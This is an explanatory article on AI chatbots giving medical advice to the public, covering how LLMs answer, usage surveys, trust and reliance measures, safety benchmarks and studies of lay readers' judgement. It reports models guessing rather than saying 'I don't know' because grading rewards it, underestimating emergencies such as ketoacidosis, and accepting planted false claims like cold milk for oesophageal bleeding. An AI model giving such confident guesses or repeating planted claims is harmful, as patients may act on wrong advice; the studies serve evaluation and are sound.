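# AI medical advice for the public: persuasive text, misplaced trust and how design can correct it

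## What is AI medical advice, and when is trust in it well placed?

AI medical advice is an answer that a computer program writes to a health question, usually for a member of the public. The program is nearly always a large language model (LLM), which has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of writing will probably continue. LLMs power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lay users (people without medical training) ask these chatbots about anything from an unfamiliar word in a lab report to whether a chest pain needs urgent care.

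Many AI answers to medical questions are right, but some are wrong, and the wrong ones read much like the right ones. People can be harmed by acting on a bad answer or by ignoring a good one. Whether trust is well placed therefore depends on the particular answer as well as the system that produced it.

### How a model answers a health question

When a user asks whether to stop taking a new blood pressure tablet that makes them dizzy, the model processes the message as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it computes the probability that this token comes next. It picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of internal numbers. Training adjusts these numbers first so that the model predicts existing text well, and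 then so that it produces the kind of answer graders prefer.

Medical facts enter this process indirectly. Textbooks, leaflets and health sites repeat that some blood pressure drugs cause dizziness, so a sentence saying this is a likely continuation, and it is also true. But the basic process has no separate step that checks whether the finished sentence is true. Many products now add a web search or let the model work through a problem at length before it replies. Either can catch mistakes, though the model still generates the reply token by token.

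When the model has little relevant information, it tends to answer anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare it to a student who guesses on a hard exam rather than leave a blank. A plausible but false statement produced this way is usually called a "hallucination". Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations partly to statistics, because a model that cannot separate true statements from false ones will sometimes produce false ones, and partly to the way developers grade models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. They propose changing how the established tests are scored so that guessing no longer has this advantage.

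The wording gives little warning of any of this. A model learns fluency, meaning how easily a text reads, from every well-formed sentence in its training text, but it may have met a particular fact about a rare drug interaction only a handful of times. As one would expect, its prose stays smooth well beyond the limits of its knowledge.

In an exchange from *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, a condition in which air collects under the skin. A doctor on the telemedicine site HealthTap said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drainage tube, and the surgery is an elective operation that does not address an acute problem. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, replied in one tidy sentence that the surgery might help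 but that this was not certain. A lay reader may well find GPT-3's answer more judicious. GPT-3 is long obsolete and current models are far more accurate, but smooth writing is no better a sign of truth now than it was then.

### Who asks, and what they use

More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The company's figure in January 2026 was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Both are OpenAI's own counts, but outside research also suggests that health questions are common. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a panel of American volunteers shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the most common subject, at one conversation in ten, rising to about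 one in eight around five and six in the morning, when few clinics are open.

In surveys, between a quarter and a third of American adults say they use AI for health, depending on the question. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in May that 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Its February and March poll, which asked about the past year, found 32% (KFF, 2026). Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a June survey, reports that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese reported 25% for Gallup, from a late 2025 survey of more than 5,500 adults. West Health (2026), Gallup's partner in that survey, equates this to over 66 million people.

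People use AI medical advice for different purposes, and a wrong answer matters more for some than for others. In Pew's survey, 20% of all adults had used a chatbot to help understand lab results, 25% to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. A mistake in the last case can lead a person to skip the visit at which somebody would have noticed it. Of those who took a physical health question to AI, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Others rely on the chatbot instead, such as Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Texas who asks ChatGPT, not her doctor, about symptoms from her weight-loss injections (Associated Press, carried by PBS, 2026). Users also ask about other people's healthcare. OpenAI estimated that Americans sent more than 40 million such messages a week in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings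 free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot are the most common source of AI medical advice. In the Gallup survey, 61% of people who had recently used AI for health named them, and 55% named AI tools inside web search, such as the summaries Google shows with its results. People who only meant to run a search can read AI advice this way, so the surveys probably understate exposure.

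The newer kind of product connects a chatbot to the user's own records. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced one in January, as a separate space within ChatGPT. More than 70% of early users' health conversations took place elsewhere in the app, so on 23 July OpenAI opened a revised version, Health in ChatGPT. It is available on the web and on iPhones to American users aged 18 and over, including those on the free plan. Users can link Apple Health, records from supported US hospital systems, and accounts with the health companies One Medical and Function Health. With permission, ChatGPT can draw on all of this information in any conversation.

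OpenAI says that physicians tested the feature extensively, that ChatGPT "can still make mistakes", and that people should verify important information. It adds that a linked record may list a medicine the user has stopped taking. This creates a new way for an answer to be wrong, because the model can reason correctly from an out-of-date list. The answer will also look more trustworthy because it is personal.

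### Trust and reliance

Many studies ask people whether they trust AI advice, but the answers don't directly measure whether people act on it. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people work with autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, a person's expectation that something will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the machine offers. Lee and See connect the two using a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action as far as circumstances allow.

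Someone who does not much trust a chatbot may still follow its medical advice because they have nobody else to ask. Among people who had used AI for health, 19% told KFF that a major reason was not being able to afford a provider, and 18% cited not having a regular provider or not being able to get an appointment. In Gallup's survey, only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of the information, yet 14% said it had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. At least 10% of recent users therefore skipped a visit because of information they did not strongly trust. Some of those visits may have been unnecessary, so the figures do not show whether skipping them was a mistake.

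Trust figures also depend on how the question is asked. In the Gallup survey, 33% of recent users trusted AI health information, 34% distrusted it and the rest chose a neutral middle option. KFF found that 69% of those who used AI for physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information. Gallup's neutral option probably explains part of the difference. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed research on decisions that people make with AI help and concluded that measuring trust does not show whether people rely on the AI at the right moments. That requires looking at their behaviour case by case. Only 22 of the 729 search results met the review's criteria, which included an objective measure of reliance behaviour.

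### Two ways to go wrong, and a way to count them

Lee and See's review has examples of both failures from before chatbots. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a faulty navigation system in charge while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. With medical advice the first failure is overreliance, which means following advice that is wrong. The second is underreliance, which means rejecting or ignoring advice that is right. If an experimenter knows which answers are right, both are easy to express as rates:

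Overreliance rate = wrong answers followed ÷ all wrong answers

Underreliance rate = right answers not followed ÷ all right answers

Neither is much use alone. A user who ignores everything has an overreliance rate of zero, and a user who obeys everything has an underreliance rate of zero. What one wants to know is whether people treat right and wrong answers differently, and discernment captures that:

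Discernment = share of right answers followed − share of wrong answers followed

A user who follows all the advice scores zero for discernment, as does one who ignores it all or decides by tossing a coin. A user who follows every right answer and no wrong one scores 100 percentage points. Discernment also equals 100% minus the two error rates, so lowering either rate raises it if the other stays the same. Researchers have not settled on one formula. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that some present the two components separately, while others add them, take their ratio or plot them on two axes.

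A stricter way to count overreliance starts from what the user thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when the user was right at first, the AI was wrong, and the user switched. This isolates the influence of the advice, because a person who was going to the emergency room anyway has not relied on a chatbot that agrees. It works less well when people ask because they have no first answer, as lay users with a medical question often do. The broader rates above include those people.

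Trust needs a yardstick of its own. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the actual accuracy of the advice, and a simple measure of the mismatch is:

Calibration gap = accuracy the user expects − accuracy the advice has

If a user expects 90 percent of answers about rashes to be right and only 70 percent are, the user overtrusts the AI by 20 percentage points. When a user expects fewer right answers than the AI gives, Lee and See call this distrust, while Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, prefer the term undertrust. One participant in their survey trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would not matter, and 70 to 80 percent when it would. This caution is sensible, but it is not calibration, because the stakes of a question do not change how often the answers to it are right.

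A user who correctly expects 85% of answers to be right has a calibration gap of zero, but if they are equally confident in every answer, they cannot pick out the 15% that are wrong. Their trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, the ability to register differences in how capable the system is. Good discernment requires resolution at the level of individual answers.

### What a cautionary measure costs

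To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 85 right and 15 wrong, and users follow 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Assume that following a right answer always does good and following a wrong one always does harm. A designer can choose between two design changes. The first makes users warier of every answer and lowers both rates by 20 percentage points. The second halves the rate at which users follow wrong answers and doesn't change the rate for right ones.

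| | Right answers followed (of 85) | Wrong answers followed (of 15) | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 76.5 | 12 | 10 points |
| Both rates fall by 20 points | 59.5 | 9 | 10 points |
| Only the second rate halves | 76.5 | 6 | 50 points |

General wariness prevents 3 harmful acts but also prevents 17 good ones, while the targeted measure prevents 6 harmful acts and no good ones. Both measures would look successful in an experiment that showed people only wrong answers, because the loss of the 17 good acts would not show up.

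General wariness can still be justified. With these numbers, it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does, on average, more than about six times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is possible in medicine, where a missed heart attack outweighs many sound tips about colds. But the trade-off gets worse as the models improve. If 95 answers in 100 are right, general wariness stops people from acting on 19 right answers for every wrong one.

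Shekar and colleagues say designers must balance "fostering trust and promoting critical thinking", for physicians and lay people alike. The word "balance" may be slightly misleading, because it suggests that more of one means less of the other. The first measure in the table does involve that trade-off. The second achieves both, but it requires some cue that differs between right and wrong answers and that a lay user can notice and use. Fluent wording is not such a cue, and people may overestimate their ability to judge answers without one. KFF found that 56% of adults, and 69% of those who use AI for health at least monthly, were confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. Yet the lay readers in Shekar and colleagues' experiments rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers.

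Designers also cannot assume that a well-meant intervention will help. Raees and Papangelis reviewed studies mostly of novices and in settings such as education, business and leisure. They counted seven in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it worsened reliance and six with no explicit effect.

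## How often is AI medical advice wrong?

AI medical advice has no single error rate because researchers have tested different models on different tasks and counted different things as errors. In one large test of recent systems, the share of cases with a potentially severe mistake ranged from about 3% to 25%. On another set of cases, chosen to be difficult, an AI system found the right diagnosis more than twice as often as doctors. In both tests, researchers, not lay users, presented the cases to the AI.

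Draelos and colleagues put 222 patient questions to Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama3-70B and found 5% to 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the model. This range, as summarised in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), is the nearest thing to a rate for ordinary patient questions. GPT-4o and Llama3-70B date from 2024, so it is best read as a baseline for chatbots of that time.

### The NOHARM benchmark

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases) to measure how often AI medical advice could hurt a patient. The paper first appeared in 2025, but most of its current results come from tests in May and June 2026.

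The cases began as real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care sent electronically to specialists. Physicians changed details to conceal the patients' identities and chose ten cases in each of ten specialties, including cardiology, dermatology and neurology. Each of the 100 cases also has ten variants, with changes that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

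For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic, for a total of 4,249 options. Three physicians from a panel of 29, 23 of them specialists, independently rated each option on a nine-point scale. A 9 meant that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 meant that taking it could. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Otherwise it was placed in a lower tier. An automated grader built from LLMs then compared each model's written plan with the ratings. The grader agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another.

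In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment with it. GPT-5.5 advised holding off on the next dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, called it reasonable to try the drug again cautiously, with protective drugs, a slower infusion and frequent checks. The paper presents this as the weaker answer.

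The main results cover 20 LLMs and four tools built for clinicians. The LLMs include general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and medical models such as Google's MedGemma. The rate of potentially severe errors ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases across these systems. Even the worst system was safer than doing nothing, which would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

These figures describe what could happen if someone followed the advice exactly and did nothing else, not how often people were injured. The cases were also difficult enough that a primary care doctor had asked a specialist about them, and errors are probably rarer on simpler questions.

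The four clinical tools, which search medical articles and guidelines and base their answers on what they find, had the lowest rates. AMBOSS advertises the highest overall score for its tool LiSA, and Doximity advertises a top safety ranking in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026). But Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in severe errors among the four. The tools' advantage over general models is also unsettled, since a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper by Vishwanath and colleagues found that general models did better on other medical benchmarks.

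The public mostly uses general chatbots. These chatbots did better on NOHARM when the prompt asked for complete recommendations, but few patients would think to ask for that.

### What an answer leaves out

Advice can do harm by including something dangerous (an error of commission) or by leaving out something the patient needs (an error of omission). On the NOHARM benchmark, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors.

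*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark devoted to omissions, also found more harm from what models left out than from what they advised. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for harm from omissions and only 0.09 for harm from the advice it gave. Mistral Large scored a little lower for omissions (0.86) but much higher for harmful advice (0.61). This contrast suggests that making a model's recommendations safer doesn't necessarily make them more complete. Llama 4 Maverick did worst on omissions, at 2.28, and a version of Claude Opus did best, at 0.79, although Claude Opus also did the scoring.

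A lay reader has some chance of catching an error of commission, because a bad recommendation may contradict the leaflet in the medicine box or surprise a pharmacist. An omission is harder to notice because there is no statement to check. Wu and colleagues write that "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive". For example, if an answer about a urinary infection leaves out the symptoms that should send the patient back to a doctor, the reader will notice only if they already know that such a warning belongs there, and people who know that have less reason to ask.

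The 80% figure is partly due to strict marking. The grader often counted a step as missing when the answer implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A doctor might supply those steps without thinking, but a lay reader can't be relied on to do so. The benchmark is therefore rather harsh as a test of AI as an assistant to physicians, but less so as a test of AI as an adviser to the public.

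### Judging how urgent a problem is

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January 2026, within days of its launch. At the time, it ran on the model gpt-5-mini thinking.

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with symptoms and history only and another that added findings such as lab results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as poor insurance, and whether the patient passed on a remark such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious. This produced 960 responses. In each, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had set the correct levels using clinical guidelines, and in half of the cases they judged only one level acceptable. The results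 for those cases were:

| Correct level | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health judged the urgency of moderate cases well, but did badly on the mildest cases and on emergencies. It overestimated the urgency of 65% of the mildest cases, usually by one level, but never recommended an emergency department for them. It underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies, recommending a visit within 24 to 48 hours.

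The 52% figure for emergencies comes from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health underestimated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. In four other, textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), it made no such error in 128 responses. The rate across all six scenarios is 17%, so the 52% depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

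The explanations for the wrong answers are still worrying. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, then discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the ketoacidosis case, it identified the condition but called it mild and recommended care outside hospital. Ketoacidosis is by definition an emergency. Ramaswamy and colleagues infer that the system identifies classic emergencies but fails when the danger comes from how an illness is likely to progress.

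It was also inconsistent. A banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses when a 27-year-old described thoughts of taking a lot of pills, but in none when the researchers added normal lab results to the same message.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the study did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR. The objection has some merit, because the prompt demanded a single level of urgency, whereas in a normal chat the model could hedge or ask for missing details. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect ChatGPT to do no better in real use, because patients under-report symptoms. Their study can't show which effect is larger.

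Newer models have done better on a related task, but the scenarios were different, so the results can't be reliably compared directly. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. Each model gave 50 responses to high-risk scenarios. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 8% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%.

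### False claims written as clinical notes

Models can also pass on errors in the text they are given. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in early 2026, Omar, Sorin and colleagues planted false medical claims in prompts and checked whether models accepted them. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where the study's leaders work, describes three kinds of material: real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary guidance.

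Models accepted false claims more often when they appeared in discharge notes than in social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Reuters and the University of Nebraska Medical Center both say the study covered 20 models, and the latter gives a total of 3.4 million prompts. Mount Sinai's release mentions nine leading models and more than a million prompts. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* reports that larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions. The study is too early to include the strongest models of late 2026.

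Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The finding matters most for chatbots linked to medical records, because a mistake in a record appears in the format in which the models accepted false claims most often.

### MAI-DxO and the hardest diagnoses

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* in which AI did much better than doctors. Their system, MAI-DxO, coordinates an LLM to act as a panel of clinical experts. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination, and uses the answers to choose tests. It then uses the results to decide whether to order more tests, revising its hypotheses as it goes.

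The main test used very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of them correctly, while generalist physicians with reference materials diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without reference materials solved 22% of them.

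The comparison somewhat favors the system. Specialists or teams usually handle such cases, and the study included neither, as Syzov (2026) points out in an article for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Syzov also reports that MAI-DxO did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models. An earlier version of the research, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), supports this. In that version, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% alone and up to 85.5% with the system.

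The simulation did not establish whether patients would fare better, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft is investigating this with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. AI has also produced strong diagnostic results outside simulations. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another *Science* study, in which OpenAI's older o1 model outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency department cases.

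### Why the results differ

A model can be excellent at diagnosis and still give unsafe advice, because the studies tested different skills.

| Test | Task | Information supplied | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOHARM | Write a management plan | A doctor's summary of the case | A potentially severe error in the plan |
| ChatGPT Health test | Choose a level of urgency | One message, with or without findings | A level the physicians judged wrong |
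| *Lancet Digital Health* study | Respond to medical text | Text with a planted falsehood | Accepting the falsehood |
| MAI-DxO | Name the disease | Answers and test results on request | A wrong diagnosis |

In the ketoacidosis responses, ChatGPT Health named the right disease but sometimes gave the wrong advice. A test that scored only the diagnosis would have marked all of these responses correct.

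Results also depend on what the AI is compared with. Microsoft compared its system with generalists on cases that most of them could not solve, while NOHARM compares each plan with what a panel of physicians thought it should contain. A model can easily beat the generalists and still fall short of the panel's standard. Leading models did both in NOHARM, where they worked alone and outscored generalist physicians who had AI help.

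Error rates can also vary widely with the definition of an error. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports rates of underestimated urgency from 2% to 17%, and suggests that the lowest rate may reflect a stricter definition based on harm.

The difference in information may matter most to lay users. MAI-DxO could request a test and receive the result, which someone typing at home cannot do. In the ChatGPT Health study, adding findings such as lab results and vital signs raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, though it did not help with the emergencies. Irrelevant details can also make the advice worse. On NOHARM, every model did worse when the researchers changed the case in ways that should not have affected the advice. A patient's message is likely to have both problems, since it seldom includes measurements and the patient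 may not know which details matter.

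## Can lay readers tell accurate advice from inaccurate?

Lay readers seem able to reject crude medical errors but have much more trouble with subtle ones. In one study, participants called 95% of good AI answers valid, but also 87% of poor ones. In another, they judged 75% of accurate answers to be accurate, but only 23% of inaccurate ones. The most plausible explanation is that the poor answers in the first study contained subtler errors, though differences between the participants may also have contributed.

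### The HealthTap experiments

The first result comes from *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), published in *NEJM AI*. The paper's 2024 preprint included the exchange about lung surgery.

The researchers took 150 questions with doctors' replies from HealthTap, divided equally among six areas of medicine, and put the same questions to GPT-3. Four physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, graded the accuracy of each GPT-3 answer. Each physician gave 3 points for "yes" (all the information was accurate), 2 for "maybe" and 1 for "no" (some of it was inaccurate). The 56% of answers that scored at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high accuracy, and the other 44% as low accuracy.

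Shekar and colleagues picked 30 doctors' replies, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones for three experiments. They recruited about 100 people online for each experiment, and everyone read ten questions, each with one answer. The answers averaged 40 to 47 words, and the three types did not differ significantly in length, sentiment or reading difficulty.

The second experiment bears most directly on accuracy. Its 96 participants did not know who had written the answers. They said whether each answer was valid, then rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

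| | Doctors' replies | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would need to search for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

The high-accuracy AI answers did significantly better than the doctors' replies on validity, trust and completeness. The low-accuracy answers did not differ significantly from either the doctors' replies or the high-accuracy answers on any of these measures. Shekar and colleagues conclude that people are willing to trust inaccurate AI advice, and even act on it, much as they would a doctor's advice. Similar claims are now common. For example, the review *Generative AI and health misinformation* (2026) states that users often accept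 low-quality medical explanations as evidence-based.

### How much the ratings show

The 8-point gap in validity between the two groups of AI answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.12, above the usual threshold of 0.05), so chance could plausibly explain it. But by a rough calculation, a true gap of 15 points would also fit the data. The experiment was too small to show whether readers notice nothing or a fair amount.

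The third experiment, which used the same answers with different participants, suggests that readers did notice something. Shekar and colleagues told three groups of participants different things about who had written the answers. All three groups rated the high-accuracy AI answers as more valid, more trustworthy, more complete and more worth following than the low-accuracy ones. These twelve comparisons are not independent, because the same people gave several of the ratings, and another set of answers might have produced a different pattern. Still, accuracy probably made a small difference to these readers, although they called nearly nine in ten of the low-accuracy answers valid.

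How serious it is to trust a "low-accuracy" answer depends on what was wrong with it, and the category is broad. The physicians used "maybe" for information that was debatable or depended heavily on the situation. An answer with three maybes and one yes scored 9 points and was therefore classed as low accuracy, although no physician had found an error in it. Someone who accepts such an answer has not clearly made a mistake. The physicians graded accuracy, completeness and how definite the advice was, but not harm, so the preprint's claim that participants tended to follow "potentially harmful" advice goes beyond the grades.

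The graders also knew that an AI had written the answers, and this may have lowered their marks. Shekar and colleagues checked by asking three of the four to grade the doctors' replies as well, again knowing the source. Six other physicians graded a mixture of doctors' and AI answers without knowing which was which. Each answer received three grades in each condition, for a maximum of 9 points. The average accuracy scores were:

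| | Doctors' replies | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Graders knew the source | 8.12 | 7.00 |
| Graders did not know | 8.24 | 8.11 |

Physicians who did not know the source of the answers found no significant difference between the doctors' and GPT-3's. Those who knew scored the AI answers more than a point lower for accuracy and a point lower for completeness. Both groups gave the doctors' answers nearly the same scores, so the six new graders were not simply more lenient. Shekar and colleagues conclude that the physicians were biased against AI. The two groups were different people, so their standards may have differed in some other way, but bias seems the more likely explanation.

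This also matters for the main result, because the physicians whose grades defined "low accuracy" knew the source of the answers. Graders who did not know it might have put many of those answers in the high-accuracy group. If so, the lay participants were less gullible than they appear.

The comparison with doctors is weaker still. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out that doctors tend to answer voluntarily on forums like HealthTap, and probably aim to be useful rather than thorough. One HealthTap user, who had suffered constant headaches since a brain injury four years earlier, asked how to diagnose occipital neuralgia, a nerve condition. The doctor repeated most of the question and then recommended seeing a primary care doctor or a paediatric neurologist. GPT-3 explained that diagnosis usually combines a medical history, an examination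 and tests such as scans. If readers preferred GPT-3's answer, that is not surprising, and it tells us little about how AI compares with a doctor trying to give a full answer.

The participants also had nothing at stake, because they were reading other people's questions and had no symptoms of their own. Before they said whether they would follow the advice, the survey asked them to "imagine you are asking your doctor this question", which may have made every answer seem more authoritative. Only one of the 96 participants was 65 or older.

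### Telling a chatbot from a doctor

Many studies ask lay readers to identify who wrote an answer rather than judge whether it is right. In Shekar and colleagues' first experiment, 98 people guessed the source of each answer about as accurately as chance. They were right for 50% of the doctors' replies, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones. Their confidence averaged around 4 out of 5 whether or not they guessed correctly.

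Participants did somewhat better in an earlier test. *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (Nov, Singh and Mann, 2023) reports a January 2023 experiment using ten real questions that patients had sent to one healthcare provider. The researchers asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to answer in about as many words as the provider had used. The 392 American participants knew that five of the ten answers they saw came from a chatbot, and could earn up to three dollars extra for guessing well. They correctly identified 65.5% of the chatbot's answers and 65.1% of the provider's. Accuracy ranged from 49% on the hardest question to 86% on the easiest. The bonus, knowing the split and the longer answers may all have helped, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say which did.

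Training does not seem to make people better at telling whether health advice was written by AI or a medical professional. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, showed 252 British adults advice about diabetes or back pain, written either by GPT-3.5 or by verified medical professionals on Reddit. About half of the participants first practised on examples with notes on typical signs of AI writing, such as repeating details from the question. About half had the condition themselves or lived with someone who did. Neither the practice nor experience with the condition had a detectable effect.

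Recognising AI text would not help readers much in judging accuracy. Nov and colleagues deliberately did not check whether the answers in their study were right. Of the 150 GPT-3 answers in Shekar and colleagues' study, 84 were high-accuracy and 66 were low-accuracy, so a reader who recognised and rejected them all would have rejected more high-accuracy answers than low-accuracy ones.

Beliefs about the source can still change how people rate an answer. In the third experiment, the three groups were told that the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of who had written them. High-accuracy AI answers scored 4.55 for trustworthiness with the doctor label and 4.10 with either of the others. Low-accuracy AI answers scored 4.09 with the doctor label, 3.93 with the AI label and 4.01 with the mixed label, but these differences were not significant. The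 labels had no significant effect on whether participants found the answers valid or would follow them.

Shekar and colleagues interpret this as a synergy, in which a doctor's name adds trust only when the answer is accurate. That would mean the label makes people more discerning. But a significant effect on one set of answers and a non-significant effect on another do not show that the two effects differ, which requires comparing them directly. With roughly 33 people in each label group, the apparent synergy could easily be noise.

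### A survey with more obvious errors

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found that lay readers were much better at judging accuracy. In August 2025 they surveyed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, about 15 short exchanges between a user and a medical chatbot. Each of five common problems had three exchanges, and in one of the three the chatbot's answer was inaccurate. Participants rated each exchange on a seven-point scale for whether the advice was accurate, whether the chatbot sounded confident, whether they would follow the advice, and whether they would seek a second opinion.

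Between 62% and 87% of participants agreed that the accurate answers were accurate, depending on the exchange. The results for the five inaccurate answers were:

| Health problem | Judged accurate | Neutral | Judged inaccurate | Willingness to follow (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with visual disturbance | 36% | 23% | 42% | 3.71 |
| Chest pain | 27% | 31% | 42% | 3.75 |
| Rash | 22% | 20% | 58% | 2.87 |
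| Child with high fever | 17% | 11% | 71% | 2.54 |
| Heartburn | 11% | 12% | 77% | 2.44 |

On average, participants trusted inaccurate advice two points less than accurate advice. They were also less willing to follow it, and even the least popular accurate answer, at 4.30, scored higher than the most popular inaccurate one. Age, gender, self-rated health literacy and previous use of chatbots for medical advice were not significantly associated with trust.

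These readers could tell accurate advice from inaccurate to some extent, but not reliably. More than a third accepted the wrong advice about a headache with visual disturbance, a combination that can be serious. Conversely, 30% disagreed that one of the correct answers about a feverish child was accurate, so a parent who received it might well have ignored good advice.

Denecke and Gabarron had the answers written in either a confident or a tentative style, but participants did not seem to notice the difference. Among the accurate answers, the confident ones averaged 5.4 out of 7 for sounding confident and the tentative ones 5.3. Among the inaccurate answers, both styles averaged about 4. So participants' ratings of confidence followed accuracy more closely than wording. Perhaps people judge how confident a text sounds partly by whether they believe it. The tentative answers may also not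 have been very tentative, since the researchers did not check this.

The effect of disclaimers was equally unclear. The share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer and from 41% to about 88% for those without. The disclaimers varied in wording and appeared with different medical problems, so the survey cannot isolate their effect.

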